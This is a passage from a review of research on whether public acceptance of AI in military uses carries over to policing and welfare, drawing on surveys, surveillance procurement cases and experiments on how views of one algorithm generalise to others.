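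Other researchers have tested more specific explanations for why police acquire technology. *Strategic Policing Philosophy and the Acquisition of Technology* (2019) used a survey of 749 agencies to examine whether their policing goals were associated with six technologies, including data-mining software and plate readers. *The Eyes of Law Enforcement in the New Panopticon* (2018) looked at racial differences between police departments and their communities. Hill and O'Connor (2024), in *Towards a Macro-Level Theoretical Understanding of Police Services' Acquisition of Risk Technologies*, argue that there is still too little research on the wider forces behind police purchases.

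The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Atlas of Surveillance* could help fill this gap. It lists which American agencies use which technologies, based on news articles, council agendas, company announcements and contributions from volunteers. But departments that publicise their purchases are more likely to appear in these sources. *Police Behavior Patterns Through Radio Analysis* (2026) says that many departments do not report using ShotSpotter's gunshot detectors, and suggests searching police radio traffic for references to the system's alerts. If secretive departments also own more tools, published lists will miss some of the agencies that matter most.

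A proper test would need the date each department acquired each tool and evidence of where the tool came from. Researchers could then compare departments of similar size, budget and crime rate to see whether those that already had a military-derived tool bought the next one sooner. They would also have to separate interest in automation from convenience, since a department may buy a second product only because it works with the first.

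### Federal grants and uninformed councils

National security spending can bring surveillance tools into a city even when residents have not become more willing to accept them. Crump's *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (2016) examines how this happened in Seattle, Oakland and San Diego. The federal government offers money, often to fight terrorism, and a police department applies for it to buy equipment. The elected council may approve the grant without understanding what it will pay for, or may not be involved. Once the equipment arrives, police can also use it against ordinary crime.

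Seattle's council approved the purchase of surveillance drones without realising it. Members learned of the purchase about two years later, when they saw the drones on a table at a committee meeting. "We didn't even know we owned drones," council member Nick Licata recalled. After public opposition, the mayor ended the drone programme in 2013, and the council began requiring city departments to get its approval before buying surveillance equipment.

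Oakland's city council spent two minutes reviewing a "domain awareness center" that would connect the city's existing cameras and other sensors. Protests followed, and in 2014 the council limited the project to the port and airport. In San Diego, a regional agency developed a face recognition system and gave it to police while the elected officials who supervised the agency barely knew about the system.

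Between 2003 and 2014, two Homeland Security programmes awarded $18.3 billion to states and high-risk cities. Another $2.9 billion went to port security from 2002, and $361 million to border security between 2008 and 2014. Crump could not calculate how much of this paid for surveillance, because few programmes record surveillance spending separately from spending on weapons, training and other equipment.

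Grants may explain some of the overlap between security spending and civilian surveillance. A government worried about terrorism may increase its military budget and also give police grants for cameras, even if the army never used the cameras first and residents never approved them. Private donations had a similar effect in Baltimore and New Orleans.

Supporters of the grants can argue that terrorism is a national problem and that local police cannot prepare for it on local budgets alone. Crump objects mainly to a federal agency deciding what to fund when it does not answer to the city's voters and often does not require rules for using the equipment. She wants elected representatives to approve each technology after proper disclosure, with a written policy for its use.

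Crump chose three places where surveillance had become controversial, so her study cannot show how often councils approve surveillance tools unknowingly. In Seattle and Oakland, officials restricted the technology once the public understood it. Someone counting adopters from the original purchase records would have included both cities, although many residents objected as soon as they found out.

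## Do people who accept AI in one domain accept it in others?

Surveys measure acceptance more directly than purchase records do. Researchers would learn most by asking the same people about AI in war, policing and welfare, then checking whether those who accept one use are more likely to accept the others. Two large surveys each provide part of that comparison, one covering six military uses and the other covering military, police and other public uses.

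### Six military uses in nine countries

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people for *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), 1,000 each in the United States, Britain, China, Taiwan, Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Finland. The polling company Ipsos ran the survey online between late January and early March 2026. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

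Three of the uses involved lethal force and three did not. Across the three uses in each group, the AI system's authority increased from supplying analysis, to recommending what soldiers should do, to acting by itself. The table gives the average ratings in four of the countries.

| Military use of AI | UK | US | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | 5.08 | 5.22 | 5.33 | 5.50 |
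| Recommending safe evacuation routes | 4.94 | 5.15 | 5.10 | 5.47 |
| Controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications | 4.71 | 4.99 | 4.91 | 5.52 |
| Identifying possible targets for air strikes | 4.67 | 4.85 | 4.92 | 5.41 |
| Suggesting attack options during combat | 4.45 | 4.83 | 4.80 | 5.40 |
| Destroying enemy units without human intervention | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.15 | 4.98 |

In all nine countries, people rated the three non-lethal uses higher on average than the three lethal ones, and gave the autonomous weapon the lowest rating. The question described that weapon as a defence system, so an offensive one might have scored even lower.

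Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint of the scale as 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. The mistake makes little difference because only one of the 54 national averages, Britain's 3.89 for the autonomous weapon, falls below 4.

About 1,100 people rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess". They were more likely to be older, female and less educated, to see fewer benefits in AI, and to oppose lethal autonomy on principle. The averages exclude these people and so may overstate how widely the public accepts military AI.

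### How general attitudes predict support

A general AI attitude is a person's overall view of AI's benefits and risks, measured apart from any one use. Jungherr and colleagues measured perceived benefits with four statements: AI will help the economy grow, governments plan and manage crises, parties communicate with voters, and humanity deal with threats to its existence. Four other statements covered the risks of lost jobs, lost control over people's lives, manipulated voters, and threats to humanity's existence.

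They also measured two attitudes that might matter more for weapons. One was hawkishness, or willingness to see one's country use military force. The other was principled opposition to lethal autonomy, which they measured partly with the statement that machines should never decide about life and death without human control.

Their statistical model predicts a person's average rating of the six uses. Leaving out some smaller terms, it is:

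support = national baseline + 0.63 × benefits + 0.23 × hawkishness + 0.13 × risks − 0.02 × opposition

Each predictor is expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. Suppose two Germans differ on only one predictor in the model, perceived benefits, where one is a standard deviation above average and the other a standard deviation below. The model predicts that their ratings of military AI will differ by 2 × 0.63, or 1.26 points on the seven-point scale. If they instead differed by the same amount only in principled opposition, their predicted ratings would be almost identical.

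The 0.63 is in points on the rating scale, not a correlation. Support has a standard deviation of about 1.28 points, judging by the published variances, so a rise of one standard deviation in perceived benefits goes with a rise of about half a standard deviation in support. That is a strong relationship for a survey, but all the predictors together account for only about 39 per cent of the variation in support between people.

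Principled opposition matters more when the question is about the autonomous weapon alone.

| Predictor | All six uses | Autonomous weapon only |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived benefits of AI | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Hawkishness | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Perceived risks of AI | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Confidence in the international order | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Principled opposition to lethal autonomy | −0.02 | −0.17 |

People who object in principle to autonomous weapons mostly do not object to software that reads satellite images. Principled opposition was associated with slightly more support for the three non-lethal uses (0.04). Jungherr and colleagues had not planned these separate analyses before collecting the data, but the results are consistent with the ratings, in which people rated the autonomous weapon quite differently from every other use.

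Survey data give good support to the conclusion that people judge military AI largely as they judge AI in general. The researchers also suggest that "smart toasters" may shape opinion more than killer robots do, but this goes further than the data, because the survey measured beliefs about what AI will do for society, not people's experience with household devices. One of the survey's four statements about AI's benefits also concerns government planning and crises, which is already close to public uses of AI. Views of military AI could also shape views of AI in general, since someone impressed by military AI may decide that AI benefits society.

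In the survey, a general attitude predicted acceptance of military AI. The survey had no questions about AI in policing or welfare, so it does not show whether the same attitude predicts acceptance of civilian AI.

### Why people who saw more risk were more supportive

Jungherr and colleagues found that people who worried about AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. They offer two explanations. Some people may think their own army needs a dangerous technology because rival armies will have it. Others may regard AI as powerful, and so expect both large benefits and large risks.

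Some people see autonomous weapons as beneficial and are also concerned about them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, cites a survey in which 41 per cent of people called these weapons beneficial and 71 per cent were concerned about them. The figures add up to 112 per cent, so at least 12 per cent must have given both answers.

Another possible explanation is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement a questionnaire gives them, or to choose high numbers. They would score high on benefits, risks and support for military AI, which would make the three appear related. The same habit could explain why people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive, another result that Jungherr and colleagues had not expected.

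Ipsos removed 1,388 people who answered too fast or gave the same answer throughout a list, which should have reduced the problem. Milder versions of the habit would have passed these checks. Because every statement in both sets was worded so that agreement raised the score, they could have inflated the figure for perceived benefits and hidden some of the effect of principled opposition. They are unlikely to account for a relationship as strong as 0.63, but the much smaller figure for risks is less certain.

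### Nine uses, from disaster planning to prison sentences

An older American survey comes closer to comparing domains. Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, analysed answers that 690 local officials gave in October 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. The officials rated nine uses of AI, including two military uses and several related to policing and the courts. Net support in the table is the share in favour minus the share against, in percentage points. The last column shows whether officials who used AI themselves (at home, at work or through services such as Netflix) had significantly different views of each use.

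| Use of AI | Net support | Own use of AI predicts views |
|---|---|---|
| Planning for natural disasters | +45 | Yes |
| Surveillance of military targets | +38 | Yes |
| Surveillance of criminal suspects, including face recognition | +20 | No |
| Responding to emergency calls | +18 | Yes |
| Decisions about the organ transplant list | Below zero | Yes |
| Use of military force | −12 | No |
| Hiring and promoting local officials | −25 | Yes |
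| Monitoring the general population for illegal behaviour | −27 | No |
| Decisions about prison sentences | −32 | No |

Military and civilian uses appear in both halves of the list. The two military uses are 50 points apart, while surveillance of military targets and surveillance of criminal suspects are only 18 points apart. Surveillance of suspects and surveillance of everybody are both domestic, but they are 47 points apart. These officials seem to have cared less about which institution used the software than about whom it watched and what could happen to those people. If so, asking whether people accept "military AI" or "police AI" combines uses that they judge very differently.

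In Horowitz and Kahn's published table, experience with AI predicts the officials' views on only five of the nine uses, and face recognition is not among them. Concern about biased algorithms predicts views on all nine. Whether an official puts privacy ahead of gathering information predicts views on every use except disaster planning. Horowitz and Kahn nevertheless describe experience as the most consistent influence, and their abstract includes face recognition among the uses it predicts.

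A result counts as significant in the table if chance would produce it less than one time in ten, which is a lenient standard. A predictor with no real effect would, on average, appear significant for about one of the nine uses tested. Concern about bias, the privacy question and experience were each significant for many more uses than that, but experience was not significant for any of the most coercive ones: monitoring the population, sentencing and military force.

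The officials were not typical of the public. Their average age was between 55 and 60, and only a third were women. Opinion may also have changed a great deal since 2020, so the survey is better evidence of how people distinguish between uses than of how many would accept each one today.

### Answers that go together and averages that differ

People who accept one use of AI more readily than other people do are likely to accept other uses more readily too, but average support still differs sharply from one use to another. Jungherr and colleagues found both patterns in the same data. Ratings of the lethal and non-lethal military uses had a correlation of 0.77 (1 is a perfect correlation), even though people in every country rated the lethal uses lower.

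In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 70 accept AI for military surveillance and 25 accept it for prison sentences.

| | Accept AI in sentencing | Reject AI in sentencing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept military surveillance | 24 | 46 | 70 |
| Reject military surveillance | 1 | 29 | 30 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Among people who accept AI in military surveillance, 34 per cent also accept it in sentencing, compared with 3 per cent of those who reject the military use. Acceptance in one domain is therefore a good predictor of acceptance in the other. But two-thirds of the people who accept the military use reject the civilian one, so a government cannot infer that people who approve of its surveillance drones would also approve of automated sentencing.

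The correlation of 0.77 is unlikely to hold between domains. Both sets of military questions appeared in one list with the same answer scale, and all six questions had a military setting, so opinions about the armed forces affected every answer. Ratings of a targeting system and a benefit-fraud score would have less in common.

The research that Biały and colleagues reviewed mostly reports average levels of support, which they stress depend heavily on what the technology is used for. They cite a 2024 American survey by Boudreaux and colleagues, in which more than 80 per cent of people supported risk assessment software for emergencies such as hurricanes. Fewer than 45 per cent supported using it to judge whether someone might commit a violent crime, and only 36 per cent to judge whether someone might break immigration law. Support for licence-plate readers ranged from almost 80 per cent for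 tracking a car suspected of involvement in a crime to under 30 per cent for identifying the owners of cars at polling places.

Details can matter as much for weapons. In a 2015 American experiment, also in the review, 41 per cent of participants supported autonomous weapons described as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives. Support rose to 61 per cent when the weapons were described as more effective and as protecting American soldiers.

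Countries' average support for one use of AI does not consistently match their support for another either. In a 2019 survey by Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 67 per cent of people in China accepted face recognition, compared with 50 per cent in the United States, 48 per cent in Britain and 38 per cent in Germany. China also has the highest average support for military AI in the 2026 survey. But Germans, who were the least willing to accept face recognition, rated military AI higher than the British did. Results from four countries and two different questionnaires cannot establish a pattern, but they give no reason to assume that public support for one use in a country indicates support for another.

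### A shared cause or a spillover

If people who accept military AI also tend to accept police AI, their general attitude to AI is an obvious candidate for the common cause. Suppose that attitude has a correlation of 0.5 with support for a military use and 0.5 with support for a police use, and nothing else connects the two. Support for the two uses would then have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If half the public accepts each use and attitudes follow a bell curve, about 58 per cent of people who accept the military use would also accept the police use, compared with 42 per cent of people who reject the military use.

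If support for military drones and support for police software are linked only through people's general attitude toward AI, then among people with the same general attitude, those who accept drones would be no more likely to support police software than those who don't. A campaign that made the public more comfortable with military drones would increase support for police software only if it also improved people's opinion of AI as a whole.

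The figure of 0.5 for the military use is close to what Jungherr and colleagues' results imply. The figure for the police use is a guess, and the general attitude may matter less where the stakes are high. Lünich, Keller and Marcinkowski (2024) found that German students approved of AI more than the general public did in many areas of life, but not for uses that carried considerable risk for the individual. In the 2026 survey, however, perceived benefits predicted support even for the autonomous weapon. The results may differ because the German research concerned risks to people like the respondents, while the weapon threatened only enemy units.

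Politics is a second possible common cause. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, Republican officials were more likely to support face recognition of criminal suspects and the use of AI in military force, while Democrats were more likely to support AI for transplant lists and emergency calls. Party loyalty would therefore strengthen the link between accepting AI in police surveillance and accepting it in military force, and weaken the link between accepting military and medical uses. Hawkishness may have a similar effect if people who favour force abroad also favour tough policing at home.

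Horowitz and Kahn asked the same officials all nine questions, so their data could show how strongly acceptance of one use, such as military surveillance, correlates with acceptance of others, such as face recognition and automated sentencing. Their article reports the average and the predictors for each use, but not these correlations. Concern about bias lowered support across the uses, which suggests that most of the correlations are positive. The data could also show whether the correlations hold among officials of the same party with the same views on bias and privacy.

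Neither survey covered benefit decisions. A 2025 British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute covered both AI that assesses welfare eligibility and police face recognition. It found that 39 per cent of the public were concerned about police face recognition, compared with 57 per cent of Black people and 52 per cent of Asian people. Such differences are another reason to compare similar people. Acceptance of police systems could correlate with acceptance of welfare systems because the same groups distrust both, even if neither opinion influences the other.

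### Support without trust

People also support uses of AI that they do not trust. In *Exploring the Artificial Intelligence "Trust Paradox"* (2023), Sarah Kreps and colleagues asked Americans about armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. Support for using AI exceeded trust in it, most clearly for police surveillance, which also had the most support. Those who backed a technology they distrusted tended to think that its benefits outweighed its risks, that later versions would be better, or that missing out would be harmful.

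In Boudreaux and colleagues' survey, fewer than a quarter of respondents trusted the government's use of face recognition, although the public broadly accepted its use to identify criminal suspects. Horowitz and Kahn found a similar gap among local officials, 39 per cent of whom supported self-driving cars more strongly than they were willing to ride in one. The reverse was true of only 10 per cent.

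A survey that measures trust in one domain and support in another could miss a real connection between attitudes in the two, or report a difference that comes only from the wording of the questions. Support without trust may also be easier to lose. Someone who backs police software because they expect it to improve has a reason to change their mind if it doesn't, while someone who trusts the police may be more willing to tolerate its faults.

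People can also accept AI in one domain but not another because they trust the institutions using it to different degrees. Several studies in Biały and colleagues' review describe "trust transfer", in which people who trust an organisation extend that trust to the AI it uses. In a 2020 survey by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, Americans trusted the armed forces and university researchers most to develop AI, and trusted other parts of the government less than they trusted technology companies. If an American accepts military AI because they trust the army, that trust gives them no reason to accept a risk score from a welfare office.

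## Does experience in one domain change acceptance in another?

Researchers can test whether accepting AI in one domain leads people to accept it in another by randomly assigning what participants learn or by surveying the same people repeatedly, but not with a single survey. Several experiments have tested parts of this claim, and they show that people generalise from one AI system to another, but mostly between systems that do similar work.

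### How a first step can lead to a second

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as a situation where a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that others will later make a decision you oppose. His main example is a gun register that leads to confiscation. He describes six ways the first decision can lead to the second, and three are easy to recognise in surveillance.

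A first step can make the next one easier. Police can use a gun register to identify whose homes to search, which makes confiscation easier. Israel's counter-terrorism phone database made it easier to trace infections in 2020, because the Health Ministry did not need a new system.

Adopting a practice in one domain can also change attitudes toward its use in another. Volokh argues in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, that people may assume the reasons for an existing rule are probably sound. Travellers used to face recognition at the border might conclude that it is reasonable for police to scan faces in the street.

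Finally, a first step can make the next one easier by shifting political power. A burdensome gun register might discourage people from buying guns, which would leave fewer voters to oppose confiscation. Police surveillance of protest groups could similarly frighten members away, leaving fewer organised opponents when the police ask for another tool.

Of these three routes, only the change in attitudes requires anyone to think differently about surveillance. In a town of 100 voters, 30 might want face recognition at any price, 30 might want it only if it is cheap, and 40 might oppose it. While the town has no cameras, the system is expensive and only the first 30 support it. Once the town buys cameras to manage traffic, face recognition costs little to add, and a pollster would report that support had doubled to 60, although nobody had changed their mind about whether police should use it.

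A first step can also provoke resistance. Volokh notes that a gun register might energise gun-rights groups. In Seattle, the discovery of the police drones led the council to tighten its control over surveillance purchases. Volokh also concedes that it is very hard to prove that one law caused another. England, New York City and Australia all confiscated some guns after registering them, but he says nobody can be sure the registers contributed.

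### Stretching a category

*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) reports three experiments on one way attitudes might shift. They tested whether accepting a borderline case stretches a category, so that the next case seems to belong in it too.

An earlier conference paper, *The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006), describes the method. Sixty psychology students read about areas of Finnish countryside that qualified for protection if they had an unusually high number of large animal species. Areas with 224 and 259 species qualified, while areas with 114 and 149 did not. Some students then decided whether an area with 179 species should qualify, and others rated a slippery slope argument about it.

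The students also read about another area, which had 194 species in one version and 218 in the other. An area with 179 species is closer to 194 than to the rejected area's 149, so it should look eligible if the area with 194 is accepted. But 179 is closer to 149 than to 218, so accepting the area with 218 should help it much less. The experiments supported this explanation. They also suggest that a slippery slope argument is more convincing when its start and end are more alike.

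If people sort uses of AI in the same way, acceptance should spread to similar uses first. The American local officials surveyed in 2020 supported AI surveillance of both military targets and criminal suspects, but opposed AI in sentencing. A successful military surveillance system might therefore make police surveillance more acceptable long before it affected views of sentencing. This is only a prediction. Unlike judging uses of AI, counting species raises no moral question, and the students had nothing to lose if the category grew.

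### When one government algorithm fails

The best evidence that opinions spread between government systems concerns failure. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. Its title refers to people's tendency to generalise one algorithm's failure to other algorithms more than they generalise one person's failure to other people.

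In a typical study, participants read about Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had given her 56 hours of home care a week and then cut this to 32 without explanation. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, as in the real case, and half that a person had. They then rated, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely), how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for Kentucky was to miscalculate benefits.

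| Failure, and the agency that participants then judged | Rating after an algorithm failed | Rating after a person failed | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits in Arkansas, then Kentucky | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Fraud checks in Michigan, then the participant's own state (technology workers) | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits in Michigan, then Arkansas | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
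| Family benefits in Michigan, then the participant's own state (parents and expectant parents) | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Police monitoring of child abuse in Pennsylvania, then Rhode Island | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

The effect size, d, is the gap between the two groups' average ratings, measured in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.36 means that a random person who read about the algorithm would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 60 per cent of the time. In the police study, this would happen about 76 per cent of the time.

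Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to people's tendency to think that members of a group they don't belong to are all alike. Participants rated how far they belonged to the same group as various officials and algorithms, giving the officials 5.34 out of 7 and the algorithms 1.86. They also thought algorithms resembled one another more than officials did, and this belief statistically accounted for about 70 per cent of the gap in the study of unemployment benefits.

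A further experiment tested the explanation by telling some participants that states use different contractors and that their algorithms have very little in common. Among these participants the gap almost disappeared, with ratings of 4.64 for the algorithm and 4.45 for the person. This supports the explanation, though the text came close to telling participants what to conclude. Government agencies also can't always truthfully say that their algorithms differ. When several agencies buy the same Palantir product, a failure at one is a good reason to worry about the others.

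Human oversight also removed the gap. After reading about a failed algorithm, participants rated another algorithm 5.39 if it would make the final decision and 4.30 if it would assist a human official. People may be wrong to find oversight reassuring, because Michigan's staff also took part in many wrong fraud findings. Knowledge of AI made no difference, but people who were uncomfortable with new technology generalised more from the first algorithm's failure.

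Participants who read about an algorithm's mistake also said they were less willing to apply for benefits from an agency that used an algorithm. In the police study, trust in the Rhode Island department averaged 2.52 out of 7 if it used an algorithm and 4.02 if it used a person.

The experiments compare people who read about an algorithm's failure with people who read about a human's, with no group that read about neither, so they cannot show how much reading about a failure lowered anyone's opinion. Some of the distrust of the Rhode Island police may reflect dislike of using software to monitor child abuse. The two agencies in each study also did much the same job. The effect of a failure carried over from one benefits office to another and from one police department to another, but no study tested whether an army's failed targeting software would make people distrust a welfare office.

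### Does success spread too?

Longoni and colleagues tested only failures, but Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) also tested successes in *Human Learning about AI*. They asked 911 people to predict whether ChatGPT would solve a school maths problem, then revealed how it had done on a different problem and asked for the prediction again. Expectations rose more after success on a problem that humans find hard than after success on an easy one, and fell more after failure on an easy problem than after failure on a hard one.

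People treated the software as if it had a general ability like a student's. That was a mistake with the version of ChatGPT in the experiment, because its success on a problem was unrelated to how hard humans found that problem.

In another experiment, 117 participants gave 60 problems either to a human or to an AI and saw each result. The AI solved 66 per cent of both the easy and the hard problems, while humans solved 78 per cent of the easy ones and 23 per cent of the hard ones, so the best choice was to give the AI only the hard problems. But when the AI had a name and a human manner, 34 per cent of participants were giving it every problem by the end, compared with 15 per cent when it appeared as a plain "black box". With ten problems of each kind, giving the AI everything would produce about 13.2 correct answers, compared with 14.4 if it got only the hard ones.

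People who see an AI solve one maths problem may expect it to solve another, but this confidence may not extend much further. Dreyfuss and Raux cite work by Vafa and colleagues in which people used an AI's ability in maths to judge its ability in physics, but not in literature. Someone who hears that military software found a hidden missile launcher may expect it to find a stolen car, yet have no view on whether it could assess a disability claim. Even people who expect the software to work may object to its use.

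*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports an experiment on British public services in which about 1,200 people read short descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions. Some described human officials doing the work, and others described AI doing routine parts of it well. The favourable AI descriptions raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but they also strengthened the feeling that people were losing control of important decisions, from 4.14 to about 4.50 out of 7. The share who wanted the state to use more AI fell from 45 to 23 per cent.

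That fall may not mean that approval dropped, because someone who has just read about AI handling welfare claims well may think the state already uses enough AI. The results are clearer for the other versions, which described the same benefits but added that the state might become dependent on AI, that its decisions were hard to understand, or that citizens could not properly challenge them. After reading these, between 66 and 71 per cent of people wanted less AI. A success may do little to win support for further uses if people hear about its risks at the same time.

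### Familiarity and personal experience

Familiarity might make people more accepting even if they never hear about a particular success. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) compared surveys of 1,000 Americans in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. Respondents rated their support for four autonomous technologies from 1 to 4.

| Autonomous technology | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 2.35 | 2.41 |
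| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 |
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 |

In 2020, people with the most knowledge and experience of AI were more supportive of its use in vehicles, surgery and cyber defence than those with the least, by 6 to 10 per cent. The two groups did not differ significantly in their support for its use in weapons. But the weapons result depends on the measure. People who used AI at home or at work were also more supportive of its use in weapons, while correct answers to questions about AI did not predict support for any of the four uses.

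Experience of a similar task predicted support more strongly. Of the people who had never used a ride-sharing app, 42 per cent supported self-driving cars, compared with more than 60 per cent of those who had. The gap remained after Horowitz and colleagues allowed for age, education and other differences. People who have already let a stranger drive them may find it easier to let a machine do it, though people who like new technology may also be keener on both.

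Opposition to the two military uses rose slightly between the surveys. Support for surgery also fell, so the change may not have been specific to military uses. The surveys also covered different people, so they can't show how individuals changed their views. If a tenth of the public had come to accept autonomous weapons and another tenth had turned against them, the average would have stayed about the same.

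A 2023 experiment with more than 1,500 American workers on an online job platform tested the effect of personal experience more directly. The employer told some workers that an algorithm had decided whether they were suitable for a better-paid task, and told others that a staff member had decided. Several days later, in what looked like an unrelated survey, the workers said whether they would support using algorithms instead of officials to make decisions such as where to send police patrols, who should receive food stamps and who should get parole.

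Workers who believed an algorithm had judged them were less satisfied and put in less effort. But their views on algorithms in government did not measurably change, whether or not they got the better task. They seem to have seen the decision as specific to that job. The decision was also worth only $2, and an algorithm that refused someone a mortgage might affect their views more.

The material workers read during the task did change their views. Compared with workers who read about fashion, those who read mostly favourable expert comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who read mostly critical comments were 8 points less likely. Opinions on using AI in parole decisions hardly changed. General information about AI can therefore change views of several government uses at once, but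 it seems to have little effect where the software helps decide whether to punish someone.

### The missing test of military and civilian AI

Nobody appears to have shown people a military use of AI and then measured whether they became more willing to accept a civilian one. The polls on Israel's phone tracking came close to a natural test, because the country had just started using a counter-terrorism tool for public health, but each poll used a different question.

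A panel survey would ask the same people the same questions every year about uses such as military surveillance, police face recognition and benefit-fraud scores. Researchers could then check whether people who became more accepting of the military use one year became more accepting of the police use the next. They would also need to check whether the change happened in the opposite order, and to record each person's general attitude to AI, politics, and trust in the army and police. Even then, a terrorist attack could change views of the military use immediately and views of the police use more slowly, which would look like one opinion causing the other.

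An experiment could rule that out by assigning participants at random to read one of four news stories:

- An army uses AI to find enemy vehicles in drone pictures, and it works well.
- The same army does the same job equally well with human analysts.
- A fire service uses the same AI successfully to find wildfires.
- A town reopens its swimming pool.

A week later, a different polling company would ask all participants about AI in policing, welfare and sentencing. A parallel set of stories in which the searches go wrong would show whether failures affect acceptance in other domains more than successes do.

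The experiment would have to be large, because an effect that carries over from military use to welfare is likely to be weaker than the ones Longoni and colleagues found between similar agencies. Researchers would need nearly 1,600 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between them.

The comparisons between groups would matter more than any one group's average. If readers of the story about the army's AI became more accepting of police AI than readers of the story about human analysts, the difference would come from the AI rather than from general goodwill toward the army. If they became no more accepting than readers of the wildfire story, the AI's military use would have added nothing to the effect of good news about AI.
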